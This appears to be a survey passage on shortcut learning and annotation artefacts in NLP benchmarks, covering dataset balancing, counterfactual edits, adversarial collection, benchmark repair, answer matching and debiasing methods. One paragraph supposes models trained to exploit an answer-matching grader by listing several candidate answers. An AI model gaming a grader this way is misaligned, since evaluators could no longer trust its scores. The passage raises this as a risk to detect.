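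Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which larger models find ever subtler correlations and dataset makers filter more aggressively. Such correlations probably explain part of the rise in HellaSwag scores, since Chandak and colleagues' small classifier could still usually choose the right ending without the context. But the models may also have become better at common sense. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande with only a few solved examples in its prompt. GPT-4 therefore had much less opportunity than a fine-tuned model to learn the dataset's remaining patterns, though it may have seen the questions in its general training.

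### Balancing too little and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate their doubts about balancing with two small examples. The first is a training set of four film verdicts.

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but each pair of words still does. A model could learn what the words mean, or it could take a shortcut and memorise the four pairs. If it memorises the pairs, it will label "not very good" positive because the text contains "very good". It would also have to guess the label of "good", since it has learned nothing about that word alone.

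The obvious response is to balance pairs as well. Their other example shows what can happen then. It uses the XOR function, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| Inputs | Correct label | Label of the item added to balance the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

With only the correct labels, each input on its own appears equally often with each label, but a model can still learn the function from the pairs. Once the added items balance the pairs too, each pair has each label half the time, and the model has nothing left to learn. The same is true of text if one balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest item.

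The XOR example takes the principle further than dataset makers usually would, since all the items it adds have wrong labels, such as "negative" for "not bad". But filtering can have a surprisingly similar effect. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande's 9,248 filtered training questions, it scored no better than chance on the test. It scored 74.7% on the same test when trained on about 10,000 questions from the unfiltered set. The filter had removed most of what RoBERTa could learn from a training set of that size, whether or not it was spurious.

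Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a middle point exists that removes all spurious correlations but still leaves enough to learn. They also doubt that such a point would be desirable, because some of these correlations are useful defaults.

### Better generalisation from partial balancing

A filter that removes only some spurious correlations can still help models generalise, as Schwartz and Stanovsky accept. The best evidence comes from Le Bras and colleagues, who trained RoBERTa on the 182,000 SNLI items kept by a milder filter and tested it on the HANS items where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment.

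| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 SNLI items | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The filtered items were better training data than the full set, although there were only a third as many. Some of the gain may have come simply from the model becoming less likely to answer "entailment", since the right answer to all these HANS items is "non-entailment". Training on a set with extra neutral items could have that effect.

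Adversarial NLI, a harder inference dataset that uses all three labels, is less open to this objection. Le Bras and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on all of SNLI and another on the filtered items, then fine-tuned both on each of Adversarial NLI's three parts. The model trained first on the filtered items scored 65.1% on one part, compared with 58.5% for the other model, but it led by only 0.8 and 2.7 points on the remaining two. On several other tests of logic, word meaning and noisy text, the two kinds of training gave similar results.

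## Writing and rewriting items so that cues do not pay

Filtering can only select from existing items, so to balance the labels for a word such as "nobody" in SNLI, it would have to remove nearly every item containing the word. Adding new items in which "nobody" appears with labels other than contradiction would keep the word in the dataset while stopping it from predicting the label.

### Editing an item until its label changes

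In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers edit existing items to make a different label correct, while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing else. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data.

One SNLI premise is "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise." The original hypothesis was a contradiction, and workers edited it twice.

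| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The man has no glasses. (original) | Contradiction |
| The man wears glasses. | Entailment |
| The man wears bifocals. | Neutral |

Workers also edited premises without changing the hypothesis. For the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd", changing "elderly woman" to "elderly person" in the premise turned an entailment into a neutral pair. After these edits, the same hypothesis appears once with each label, so a classifier trained only on hypotheses sees identical text with conflicting labels. A neural network trained on the hypotheses of 8,300 ordinary SNLI items labelled 60.2% of the SNLI test set correctly. When trained on the hypotheses of 8,300 original and edited items, it labelled 44.0% correctly, compared with 34.7% for always giving the most common label.

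The table shows BERT's accuracy when it saw both sentences.

| Training items | Ordinary SNLI test | Edited hypotheses | Edited premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary | 77.8% | 66.1% | 44.6% |
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5% | 69.6% | 64.6% |
| 500,000 ordinary | 90.4% | 74.3% | 54.3% |

The gain on edited premises is large, but performance on ordinary items drops by about four points. The same editing process produced the training items and the edited test items, so some of the gain may come from learning the workers' editing patterns.

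Kaushik and colleagues got better evidence from IMDb film reviews, because they also tested the review classifiers on unedited text. In one review, a worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Words such as "horror" and "romantic", which had predicted the verdict, usually stayed in both versions and so stopped predicting it. The researchers trained five kinds of classifier on 3,400 original and edited reviews and compared them with classifiers trained on 3,400 unedited reviews. On Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts, the classifiers trained with edited reviews did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points.

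### Why edited training data helps less than expected

The results for inference did not hold up as well on outside data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 original and edited pairs and tested it on MultiNLI. It did better than a model trained on the 1,700 original pairs alone but no better than models trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, so the edited pairs helped, but no more than extra ordinary pairs did.

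One likely reason is that a minimal edit repeats most of the original's words. The edited set contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary set of the same size. If editing an item takes a worker about as long as writing a new one, Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found that a model trained on minimal edits can't distinguish an irrelevant word from an important one that the editor happened to leave alone. Suppose the premise mentions a lady's two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears with both labels, just as "horror" does in the edited reviews, and a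 model learns to ignore it, even though changing "two" to "three" would also have created a contradiction.

Joshi and He tested this by sorting the edits by type and training RoBERTa on 1,400 items at a time. The columns show accuracy on test items that workers made with each type of edit.

| Training items | Inserting words | Replacing words | Changing a negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
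| Insertions only | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Replacements only | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Training on one kind of edit improved performance on that kind and worsened it on the other two. Mixing more kinds of edit into a training set of the same size raised accuracy on MultiNLI, so variety seems to matter more than the number of edits. Better pretraining also reduced the benefit of edited data. In a comparison on MultiNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data.

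The edits also strengthened two of SNLI's best-known artefacts. After editing, a larger share of the hypotheses with negative words were contradictions, and a larger share of those that reused the premise's words were entailments. The glasses example shows how this can happen, since the contradiction contains "no" and neither edited version does. When Kaushik and colleagues' workers turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction, "no" was among the ten words they inserted most often. On MultiNLI items that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, models trained on edited data scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data.

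Language models can make larger and more varied edits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used them in *NeuroCounterfactuals* to generate reviews that resemble the original but differ from it by more than a few words. Training with these reviews improved sentiment classifiers on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training with human edits. This fits Joshi and He's emphasis on variety, though editing had already worked best on sentiment.

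Huang and colleagues still recommend using edited items for testing, as contrast sets do. A test that lacks some kinds of edit is incomplete, but models aren't trained on it, so the gaps don't lead them to ignore anything.

### Writing items that fool a model

In adversarial collection, people write items that a particular model gets wrong. Nie, Williams and colleagues built the inference dataset ANLI this way (*Adversarial NLI*, 2019). A worker received a short text and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit them, and then saw the model's probability for each label. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. When the model was wrong, two other people checked the item, and a third settled disagreements. The test sets contain only items that the model got wrong and people confirmed.

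One text explains that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are for hand-to-hand combat. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." This contradicts the text, but the model answered "entailment", as it would if it relied on word overlap.

After each round, the researchers added the new items to the training data and trained a stronger model for the next round. The last three columns show the accuracy of models trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI. XLNet is another language model from the same period.

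| Round | Model to fool | Confirmed errors, as a share of items written | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 57.4% | 73.8% | 67.6% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1% | 48.3% | 48.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 8.6% | 43.5% | 44.4% | 48.3% |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they illustrate the lasting objection that such a test measures the weaknesses of the model the writers were trying to fool. Huang and colleagues call ANLI "inherently adversarial towards the model used". The BERT model that the first-round writers had to fool scores zero on that round's test, because the test consists of its errors. RoBERTa beats XLNet by six points on the round aimed at BERT, but loses to it on both rounds aimed at RoBERTa. The low scores in those rounds leave less room for differences between models, but they don't explain why XLNet is ahead.

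Nie and colleagues point out that writers could write items against a more varied group of models. This would spread the disadvantage more evenly. The score still wouldn't estimate a model's accuracy on items not selected for difficulty.

ANLI made the older clues much less useful. A RoBERTa model trained on only the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the three rounds, no better than guessing. But when the researchers added ANLI's and FEVER's hypotheses to the training data, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. In the second and third rounds, a model also given the texts did only 2.6 and 1.6 points better. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how difficult the test sets are. It also means that RoBERTa could have got most of its advantage over guessing in those rounds from the hypotheses alone. Writing against a model discourages the clues that the model already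 uses, but writers can still introduce new ones.

Nie and colleagues also kept some writers' items out of the training data and used them only for testing. When RoBERTa had trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, it scored about 31% on both these items and the whole test. After training on ANLI as well, it scored 53.7% on the whole test and 49.7% on the unseen writers' items. This gap appears only after training on the other writers' items, so it could well come from the model learning those writers' habits, although Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible.

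The items were more clearly useful for training. Adding them to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% without lowering its score on SNLI. Its accuracy on a test of misleading negations hardly changed (61.9% to 62.2%).

### New faults in repaired benchmarks

Several teams have repaired multiple-choice benchmarks. Balepur and colleagues used BenchMarker's language-model judges to compare two repaired versions, MMLU-Pro and GoldenSwag, with the originals. The table shows the share of questions with each fault.

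| Fault | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro: implausible distractors | 7% | 17% |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro: a distractor that is also correct | 10% | 22% |
| HellaSwag and GoldenSwag: more than one right answer | 18% | 4% |
| HellaSwag and GoldenSwag: options of unequal length | 52% | 43% |
| HellaSwag and GoldenSwag: grammatical mismatches | 68% | 79% |

One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but a language model added the distractor "does not change". The two options mean the same thing, so a model can get the physics right and still be marked wrong. Ten language models averaged 79% accuracy on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, and faults like this one probably account for some of the difference.

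These figures don't show that the machine-written distractors are individually worse than the old ones. MMLU questions have three distractors and MMLU-Pro questions have up to nine, so each question has more chances to contain a bad one. If every distractor were as likely to be faulty as in MMLU, and faults occurred independently, going from three to nine would raise a 7% share of faulty questions to about 20% and a 10% share to about 27%. The actual increases are smaller. But the share of faulty questions has still roughly doubled, and that is what matters to users of the benchmark.

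GoldenSwag has far fewer questions with several right answers, as its makers intended. They wrote no new endings, so its share of grammatical mismatches rose because of which items they kept. GoldenSwag also still contains the clues that Chandak and colleagues' classifier had used to pick the right ending without the context.

Asking a language model to fix the faults has worked only partly. Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a large Qwen model to rewrite TruthfulQA questions, given a list of the writing errors in each question. Before rewriting, 97% of the questions had at least two errors. Afterwards, 64% to 68% still did, and more than half had gained a new error.

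All these rates depend on imperfect judges. The best single judge agreed with people on 82% of decisions about writing errors in such benchmarks (kappa 0.53). Comparisons between two versions of a benchmark are probably more reliable than the rates themselves, because the same judges assessed both.

### Rules from educational testing

Teachers and exam boards have dealt with guessable questions for much longer than AI researchers have. BenchMarker uses 19 rules for question writers, taken from research on nursing exams. Several directly target clues that give away the answer.

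| Rule | A benchmark question that breaks it | How it helps a guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Options should have similar length and detail | "A violent disturbance of the atmosphere with high winds" beside options such as "a large jet engine" | One option is much more detailed |
| The right answer shouldn't repeat words from the question | "In the morning you return to work, in the evening you?" Answer: "leave work" | The word "work" points to the answer |
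| Every option should fit the question's grammar | "The moon orbits an object that orbits the", with the option "mars" | The option can't complete the sentence |
| Every distractor should be plausible | 1.5 as a possible answer to a question about probability | A probability can't exceed 1 |
| The right answer shouldn't combine elements that recur in the distractors | "A plethora of snow" beside "an abundance of fire" and "absolutely zero snow outside" | The answer has the most in common with the other options |

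Other rules forbid "all of the above", which was the right answer unusually often in Hanna and Feng's sample of MMLU. They allow words such as "always" in options only if the statement is absolute. The rule about length would also have removed the strongest clue in HaluEval.

Writers apply these rules to one question at a time, so the rules can't catch a clue that appears only across a whole dataset, such as "no" in TruthfulQA or "nobody" in SNLI. A benchmark's makers still need checks such as the z-test to find those clues. Some rules also conflict with a benchmark's purpose. The rules forbid "none of the above", but researchers sometimes include it to test whether a model can reject every option.

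Most of the common rule violations made questions confusing rather than easy to guess. Models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 83% on the others. Dropping the questions that broke at least two rules moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first among ten models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth. Deleting questions at random changed the ranking less. Following the rules would therefore make scores more meaningful even where no model uses a shortcut.

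### Letting the model answer freely

A more radical remedy is to remove the options. In answer matching, a model is given only the question and writes its own answer. A second model, given the question and a reference answer, then checks whether the first model's answer matches the reference. The second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, so its task is easier than that of a judge without a reference.

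Chandak and colleagues first tried this on difficult questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose free-form answers a program can check. They graded one model's answers in several ways and measured each method's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is similar to kappa.

| Grading method | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
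| Answer matching with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| The model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the disagreements over multiple choice, the model got credit for a question it couldn't answer without the options. Some of these were presumably lucky guesses, and in others the model may have worked backwards from the options, so shortcuts don't account for all of the low agreement. Judging the options separately gave nearly the same overall accuracy as answer matching, about 50% against 52%, but the results often differed from the program's on which questions the model had got right.

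For questions with answers in words, two of the researchers graded about 800 answers from each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a small set of very difficult science questions. Larger models, when used to check answers against the reference answer, agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Even a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters came close to that level.

This seems to conflict with Valjakka and colleagues' finding that people agreed with each other much more closely than with any automatic method of labelling hallucinations. The results probably differ because Chandak and colleagues measured agreement only on questions that both graders considered specific enough to have one right answer, and asked whether an answer matched the reference, not whether everything in it was true.

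Across 17 models, answer matching also cost no more than multiple choice when DeepSeek-V3 did the matching, and less when Llama 4 Scout did. Models write longer responses when they see options, because they often solve the problem first and then, if their answer isn't listed, start again or check each option in turn. Running the matcher adds little to the cost.

On GPQA-Diamond, the change of format lowered scores by more than 20% across the models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings, while several open models fell. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that rose may have had more training for conversation, where nobody supplies a list of options.

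The method's main weakness is that many existing questions don't work without their options. "Which of the following is correct?" has no answer on its own, and other questions have several good answers. Removing such questions cut the datasets by more than half overall and left MMLU-Pro with far fewer questions on law, psychology and history. A benchmark converted this way therefore measures a narrower range of knowledge. Answer matching also doesn't suit translation, summaries or proofs, where good responses can differ too much for one reference to cover them. Wrong reference answers remain a problem, because the matcher is supposed to treat them as correct.

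Developers might also train models to exploit the matcher. Chandak and colleagues' instructions let it accept answers that contain more than the reference, so a model could list several possibilities, one of which might match. They didn't test this. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores for now, so that a model that does well only under answer matching would arouse suspicion.

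## Training models to ignore a shortcut

Many datasets with known artefacts are still used as training data because rewriting them is expensive. A developer can instead leave the items as they are and change how a model learns from them.

### When the developer knows the shortcut

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, begin by training a small bias-only model that can use nothing except the shortcut. For MultiNLI, this model sees only measures of how far the words of the premise and hypothesis overlap. They then freeze it and train the main model, BERT, on the two models' combined prediction:

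$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p_{\text{main}} + \log p_{\text{bias}})$$

A product of experts multiplies the main model's probability for each label by the bias-only model's, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After training, researchers discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

Suppose the main model is untrained and gives each of the three NLI labels a probability of one third. Because of heavy word overlap, the bias-only model gives entailment 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. The combined prediction is also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right label.

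| Case | Probability of the right label | Loss | Push on the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias-only model | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| The right label is entailment | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| The right label is neutral or contradiction | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

The last column gives the size of the gradient on the main model's score for the right label, which is how strongly training pushes that score up. Training therefore concentrates on items that the shortcut gets wrong. On those items, the main model must give the right label eight times the probability of entailment for the two labels to tie in the combined prediction.

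The formula assumes that, once the label is fixed, the shortcut's features are independent of everything else in the item. To test what happens when they aren't, Clark and colleagues added a number to the start of each hypothesis that usually matched the label, and another to the end that showed when the first was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model's prediction whenever the first number was unreliable, so it avoided the label that number suggested instead of ignoring the number. In testing, it gave that label an average probability of 22.5% in such cases, while an unbiased model would give it 33%.

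A variant called learned-mixin fixed this problem by having the main model learn how much weight to give the bias-only prediction for each item. On some real datasets, however, the weight fell almost to zero, which turned the debiasing off. An extra penalty prevents this, but Clark and colleagues chose its strength using the test set, so the results with the penalty are probably optimistic.

### Reweighting and confidence regularisation

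A simpler method multiplies each item's loss by one minus the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the right label. In the example above, this weight is 0.2 if the right label is entailment and 0.9 if it isn't.

Reweighting needs some items that a model can't answer using the shortcut. Clark and colleagues added a clue that ruled out only one of the three labels. The bias-only model gave the right label a probability of about 50% on nearly every item, so all the weights were similar. On a test set where the clue was random, reweighting raised accuracy from 68.1% to only 70.4%, while a product of experts reached 77.3%.

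Confidence regularisation, which Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, introduced, keeps every item but teaches the model to be less certain about some of them. They first train a "teacher" model in the ordinary way. They then soften its prediction $\hat{p}$ for each item:

$$S(\hat{p}, \beta)_j = \frac{\hat{p}_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k \hat{p}_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the right label. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, a $\beta$ of 0.8 softens them to 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26, while a $\beta$ of 0.1 lowers the first only to 0.87. The main model then learns to match the softened probabilities.

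The table shows BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI and on HANS, the challenge set in which word overlap gives the wrong answer half the time.

| Training | Tested by | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clark and colleagues | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| Reweighting | Clark and colleagues | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| Product of experts | Clark and colleagues | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| Ordinary | Utama and colleagues | 84.3% | 61.1% |
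| Confidence regularisation | Utama and colleagues | 84.3% | 69.1% |

Only confidence regularisation improved accuracy on HANS without lowering it on MultiNLI. Utama and colleagues found that the product of experts lost accuracy mostly on items that could be answered with the shortcut, because those items contributed little to the main model's training. But some of the gain from their own method, confidence regularisation, did not come from targeting the shortcut, since training BERT to match a teacher model's unsoftened predictions alone raised its HANS score to 64.4%.

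The averages also combine a gain on one half of HANS with a loss on the other. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) reports the two halves separately. Its ordinary BERT got 98.1% of the entailed items and 26.7% of the non-entailed items right, while Clark and colleagues' product of experts got 64.7% and 71.2%. So much of the change came from rejecting entailment more often, including where entailment was correct.

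The same thing happened on PAWS, which tests whether a model can tell that two questions with the same words mean different things. Training with a product of experts raised accuracy on pairs with different meanings from 9.8% to 49.9%, but lowered it on pairs with the same meaning from 96.9% to 71.0%. A model can answer almost 80% of the training items for this task from word overlap alone, so it has few examples from which to learn a better method.

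### When nobody has identified the shortcut

Building a bias-only model by hand requires knowing what the shortcut is. Several methods instead use a weak model, on the theory that whatever it learns first is likely to be a shortcut.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, 2020) tested this theory by adding a number to 30% of MultiNLI's training items. The number usually indicated the correct label. Early in training, BERT classified nearly every item correctly when the number matched the label and nearly every item incorrectly when it didn't. They therefore trained a copy of BERT on a small random sample of the real data to serve as the bias-only model. Using this model in a product of experts raised the HANS score from 61.5% to 68.5%, slightly above the 67.9% reached with a hand-built one.

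But accuracy on MultiNLI fell further, from 84.5% to 80.7%, probably because the copy detects several kinds of clue and so down-weights more of the training data. Gradually flattening the copy's predictions during training raised MultiNLI accuracy to 81.9% but lowered HANS accuracy to 66.8%.

Sanh and colleagues used TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million. After training on the full MultiNLI training set, it labelled almost every HANS example as entailment. They read 1,000 training items on which it was confidently wrong. In 43% of them the hypothesis contained a negation, and in another 43% the two sentences shared many words. These are the two best-known clues in NLI, and neither was specified in TinyBERT's training.

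Using TinyBERT as the bias-only model raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 26.7% to 56.4%. Accuracy on the entailed half fell from 98.1% to 81.1%, and on MultiNLI from 84.5% to 81.4%. One likely reason for the losses is that a weak model also gets easy items right without using the shortcut, and the method discounts those items too.

In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) build the bias-only model from the main model's shallow representations and train both together, which avoids a separate training stage. They report clearly better results than other debiasing methods on two of three tasks.

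In Just Train Twice, another method from 2021, a developer trains a model normally, finds the training items it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those items. The method works badly when the model makes too few mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava left it out of their tests on CivilComments, the collection of online comments, because BERT got only about 3% of the training items wrong. The mistakes can also include mislabelled items, which then get more weight in the second training.

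### Training for the worst group

The remaining methods divide the data into groups, usually by the right label and whether a clue is present. With negation as the clue, MultiNLI has six groups. The shortcut fails, for example, on the group of entailed pairs with a negation.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

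$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

Suppose a shortcut works on 95% of training items and fails on the other 5%. A model that uses it has a loss of 0.1 on the first group and 2.0 on the second, while a model that ignores it has losses of 0.3 and 0.5. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all items, which favors the model that uses the shortcut (0.195 against 0.31). Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss on the worst group, which favors the model that ignores it (0.5 against 2.0).

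Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, assumes that the model already represents the information it needs but gives it too little weight. A developer freezes everything except the final layer, which turns the internal representation into an answer, and retrains that layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. The assumption fits the evidence that BERT represents who did what to whom but still relies on word overlap to answer HANS.

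The methods differ in what someone must know beforehand. Several need group labels, which Fazla and Hashemi (2026) list in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*.

| Method | Group labels for the training set | Group labels for a validation set | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built bias-only model | No | No | What the shortcut is |
| Weak model as bias-only model | No | No | None |
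| Just Train Twice | No | Yes | None |
| Last-layer retraining | No | Yes | Which clue defines the groups |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | Which clue defines the groups |

Developers hold back a validation set for choosing settings. It is smaller than the training set, so labelling its groups takes less work. Ravuru and Srivastava avoid hand labelling altogether by sorting items into groups with the rules that UNMASK discovers.

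They also compared several methods using the same models and data, and the ranking depended on the task. On CivilComments, they measured accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, which combine eight demographic groups with the labels "toxic" and "not toxic". Ordinary BERT scored 59.0%, a product of experts 66.0% and last-layer retraining 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. Last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%.

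On NLI, the ranking of the two methods reversed. A product of experts raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4% to 63.8%, while retraining the last layer lowered its MultiNLI score by 3.4 points without a compensating gain. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the final layer can't separate grammatical patterns that are spread across all three labels. If so, the problem in NLI is only partly how BERT weights the information it already has.

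Reducing one kind of error can also increase another. For their product of experts on CivilComments, they compared UNMASK's rules with a simple list of insults as definitions of the shortcut. With UNMASK's rules, BERT flagged fewer harmless comments as toxic but missed more toxic comments, for all eight demographic groups.

### Gains that don't transfer

A developer who designs a method around HANS and then tests it on HANS learns little about other data. Clark and colleagues' results on misleading sentences added to SQuAD show how much tailoring a method to its test can matter. The added sentences never repeat numbers or pronouns from the question. When the bias-only model ignored those words too, the main model's F1 score on the challenge set rose from 42.5 to 51.8, but only to 48.3 when it didn't. Its score on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 75.9.

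Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, tested their method on other datasets. They estimated the probability of each training item's label given only the hypothesis, and weighted the item by one divided by that probability. A probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 1.25, and a probability of 0.1 gives a weight of 10. They smoothed the weights to limit the effect of bad estimates. The table shows DIIN's accuracy at the settings that made a hypothesis-only model's predictions close to guessing.

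| Test data | Trained on SNLI, before and after reweighting | Trained on MultiNLI, before and after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.0% → 78.9% | 68.5% → 61.4% |
| MultiNLI (matched) | 62.0% → 54.5% | 76.2% → 66.7% |
| SICK | 52.1% → 52.7% | 56.7% → 57.2% |
| JOCI | 45.6% → 46.2% | 41.2% → 48.6% |

The clear gain is on JOCI after training on MultiNLI, where relying on MultiNLI's clues tends to give wrong answers. The losses in the first two rows are harder to interpret. SNLI and MultiNLI have similar artefacts, so some of the lost accuracy had come from exploiting them. But accuracy also fell from 66.2% to 62.2% on MultiNLI's Hard items, which a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. Reweighting must therefore also have removed some useful ability, perhaps because a few heavily weighted items dominated the training.

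Sanh and colleagues' product of experts more than doubled accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS, but its score on MultiNLI's Hard items went from 77.0% to 76.5%. Ravuru and Srivastava's product of experts raised accuracy on HANS by 11 points and left accuracy on SNLI at about 80%. On the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, their debiased model scored between 23% and 30%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Low scores aren't surprising on that test, since it consists of items that fooled BERT or RoBERTa, but the debiasing hadn't made BERT good at judging inference in general.

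Deleting training items is an extreme form of reweighting. Liu and colleagues removed every SNLI training item that contained a phrase strongly linked to one label, which left 67% of the items. An older model called ESIM then scored 70.9% on their hard test items, compared with 67.9% after random deletion and 68.2% with all the data. Its accuracy on easy items fell from 97.6% to 92.1%.

### Replacing one shortcut with another

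A model that stops using one shortcut may start using another that nobody is measuring. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* by building datasets with two planted clues. They debiased BERT against the first and treated the second as unknown.

As intended, reweighting and a product of experts reduced the share of predictions that matched the first clue from at least 85% to about 50%, the rate expected by chance with two labels. The table shows the share that matched the second clue for four of the six tasks.

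| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two numbers is greater | 53% | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Synonym or antonym | 75% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 64% | 90% | 75% | 63% |
| What a pronoun refers to | 73% | 100% | 100% | 65% |

On two of these tasks, BERT came to rely almost completely on the second, hidden clue. A challenge set for the first clue would still have shown the debiasing as a success. Reweighting and the product of experts consistently increased reliance on the hidden clue, but confidence regularisation reduced it on three of the six tasks, contrary to Ravichander and colleagues' claim that debiasing consistently increased it.

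They also planted only the first clue, so that BERT had no second one to switch to. On the number task, a product of experts raised accuracy when the clue was absent from 86.7% to 95.2%. On the pronoun task, which requires common sense, it raised accuracy only from 50.3% to 52.8%, barely above chance. Removing a shortcut helps only if the model can learn the real task from the data it has. Because the datasets were small and artificial, the results show that these failures can happen but not how common they are. Today's models would also do much better on the pronoun task.

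A debiased model may still represent the clue internally. Ravichander and colleagues describe an experiment by Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), who trained probes to detect a shortcut's features in debiased models and found that debiasing sometimes made those features *easier* to detect. A model can represent word overlap without basing its answer on it, so this result does not necessarily mean that debiasing failed. In a product of experts, the main model may even need to recognise overlap to correct the bias-only model's mistakes. The practical risk is that later training could teach the model to use the clue again.

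### Methods from 2026

Researchers still use the product of experts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) applied it to SNLI, where accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%. Agreement with a hypothesis-only model also fell slightly, from 49.9% to 45%, and further tests still showed problems with negation and numbers.

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, remove shortcuts after fine-tuning has finished. For each matrix of weights, they subtract the values before fine-tuning from the values after it. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this change into separate components and ranks them by size. They keep the $k$ largest components and drop the rest:

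$$\widetilde{W} = W_{\text{base}} + U_k \Sigma_k V_k^\top$$

The idea behind the method is that fine-tuning stores broadly useful patterns in the large components and weaker regularities, including shortcuts, in the small ones. The method was tested on three models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using CivilComments, MultiNLI, FEVER and Quora Question Pairs. The measure for each dataset was the gap in accuracy between items that fit the shortcut and items that don't. Keeping 5% to 20% of the components narrowed the gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

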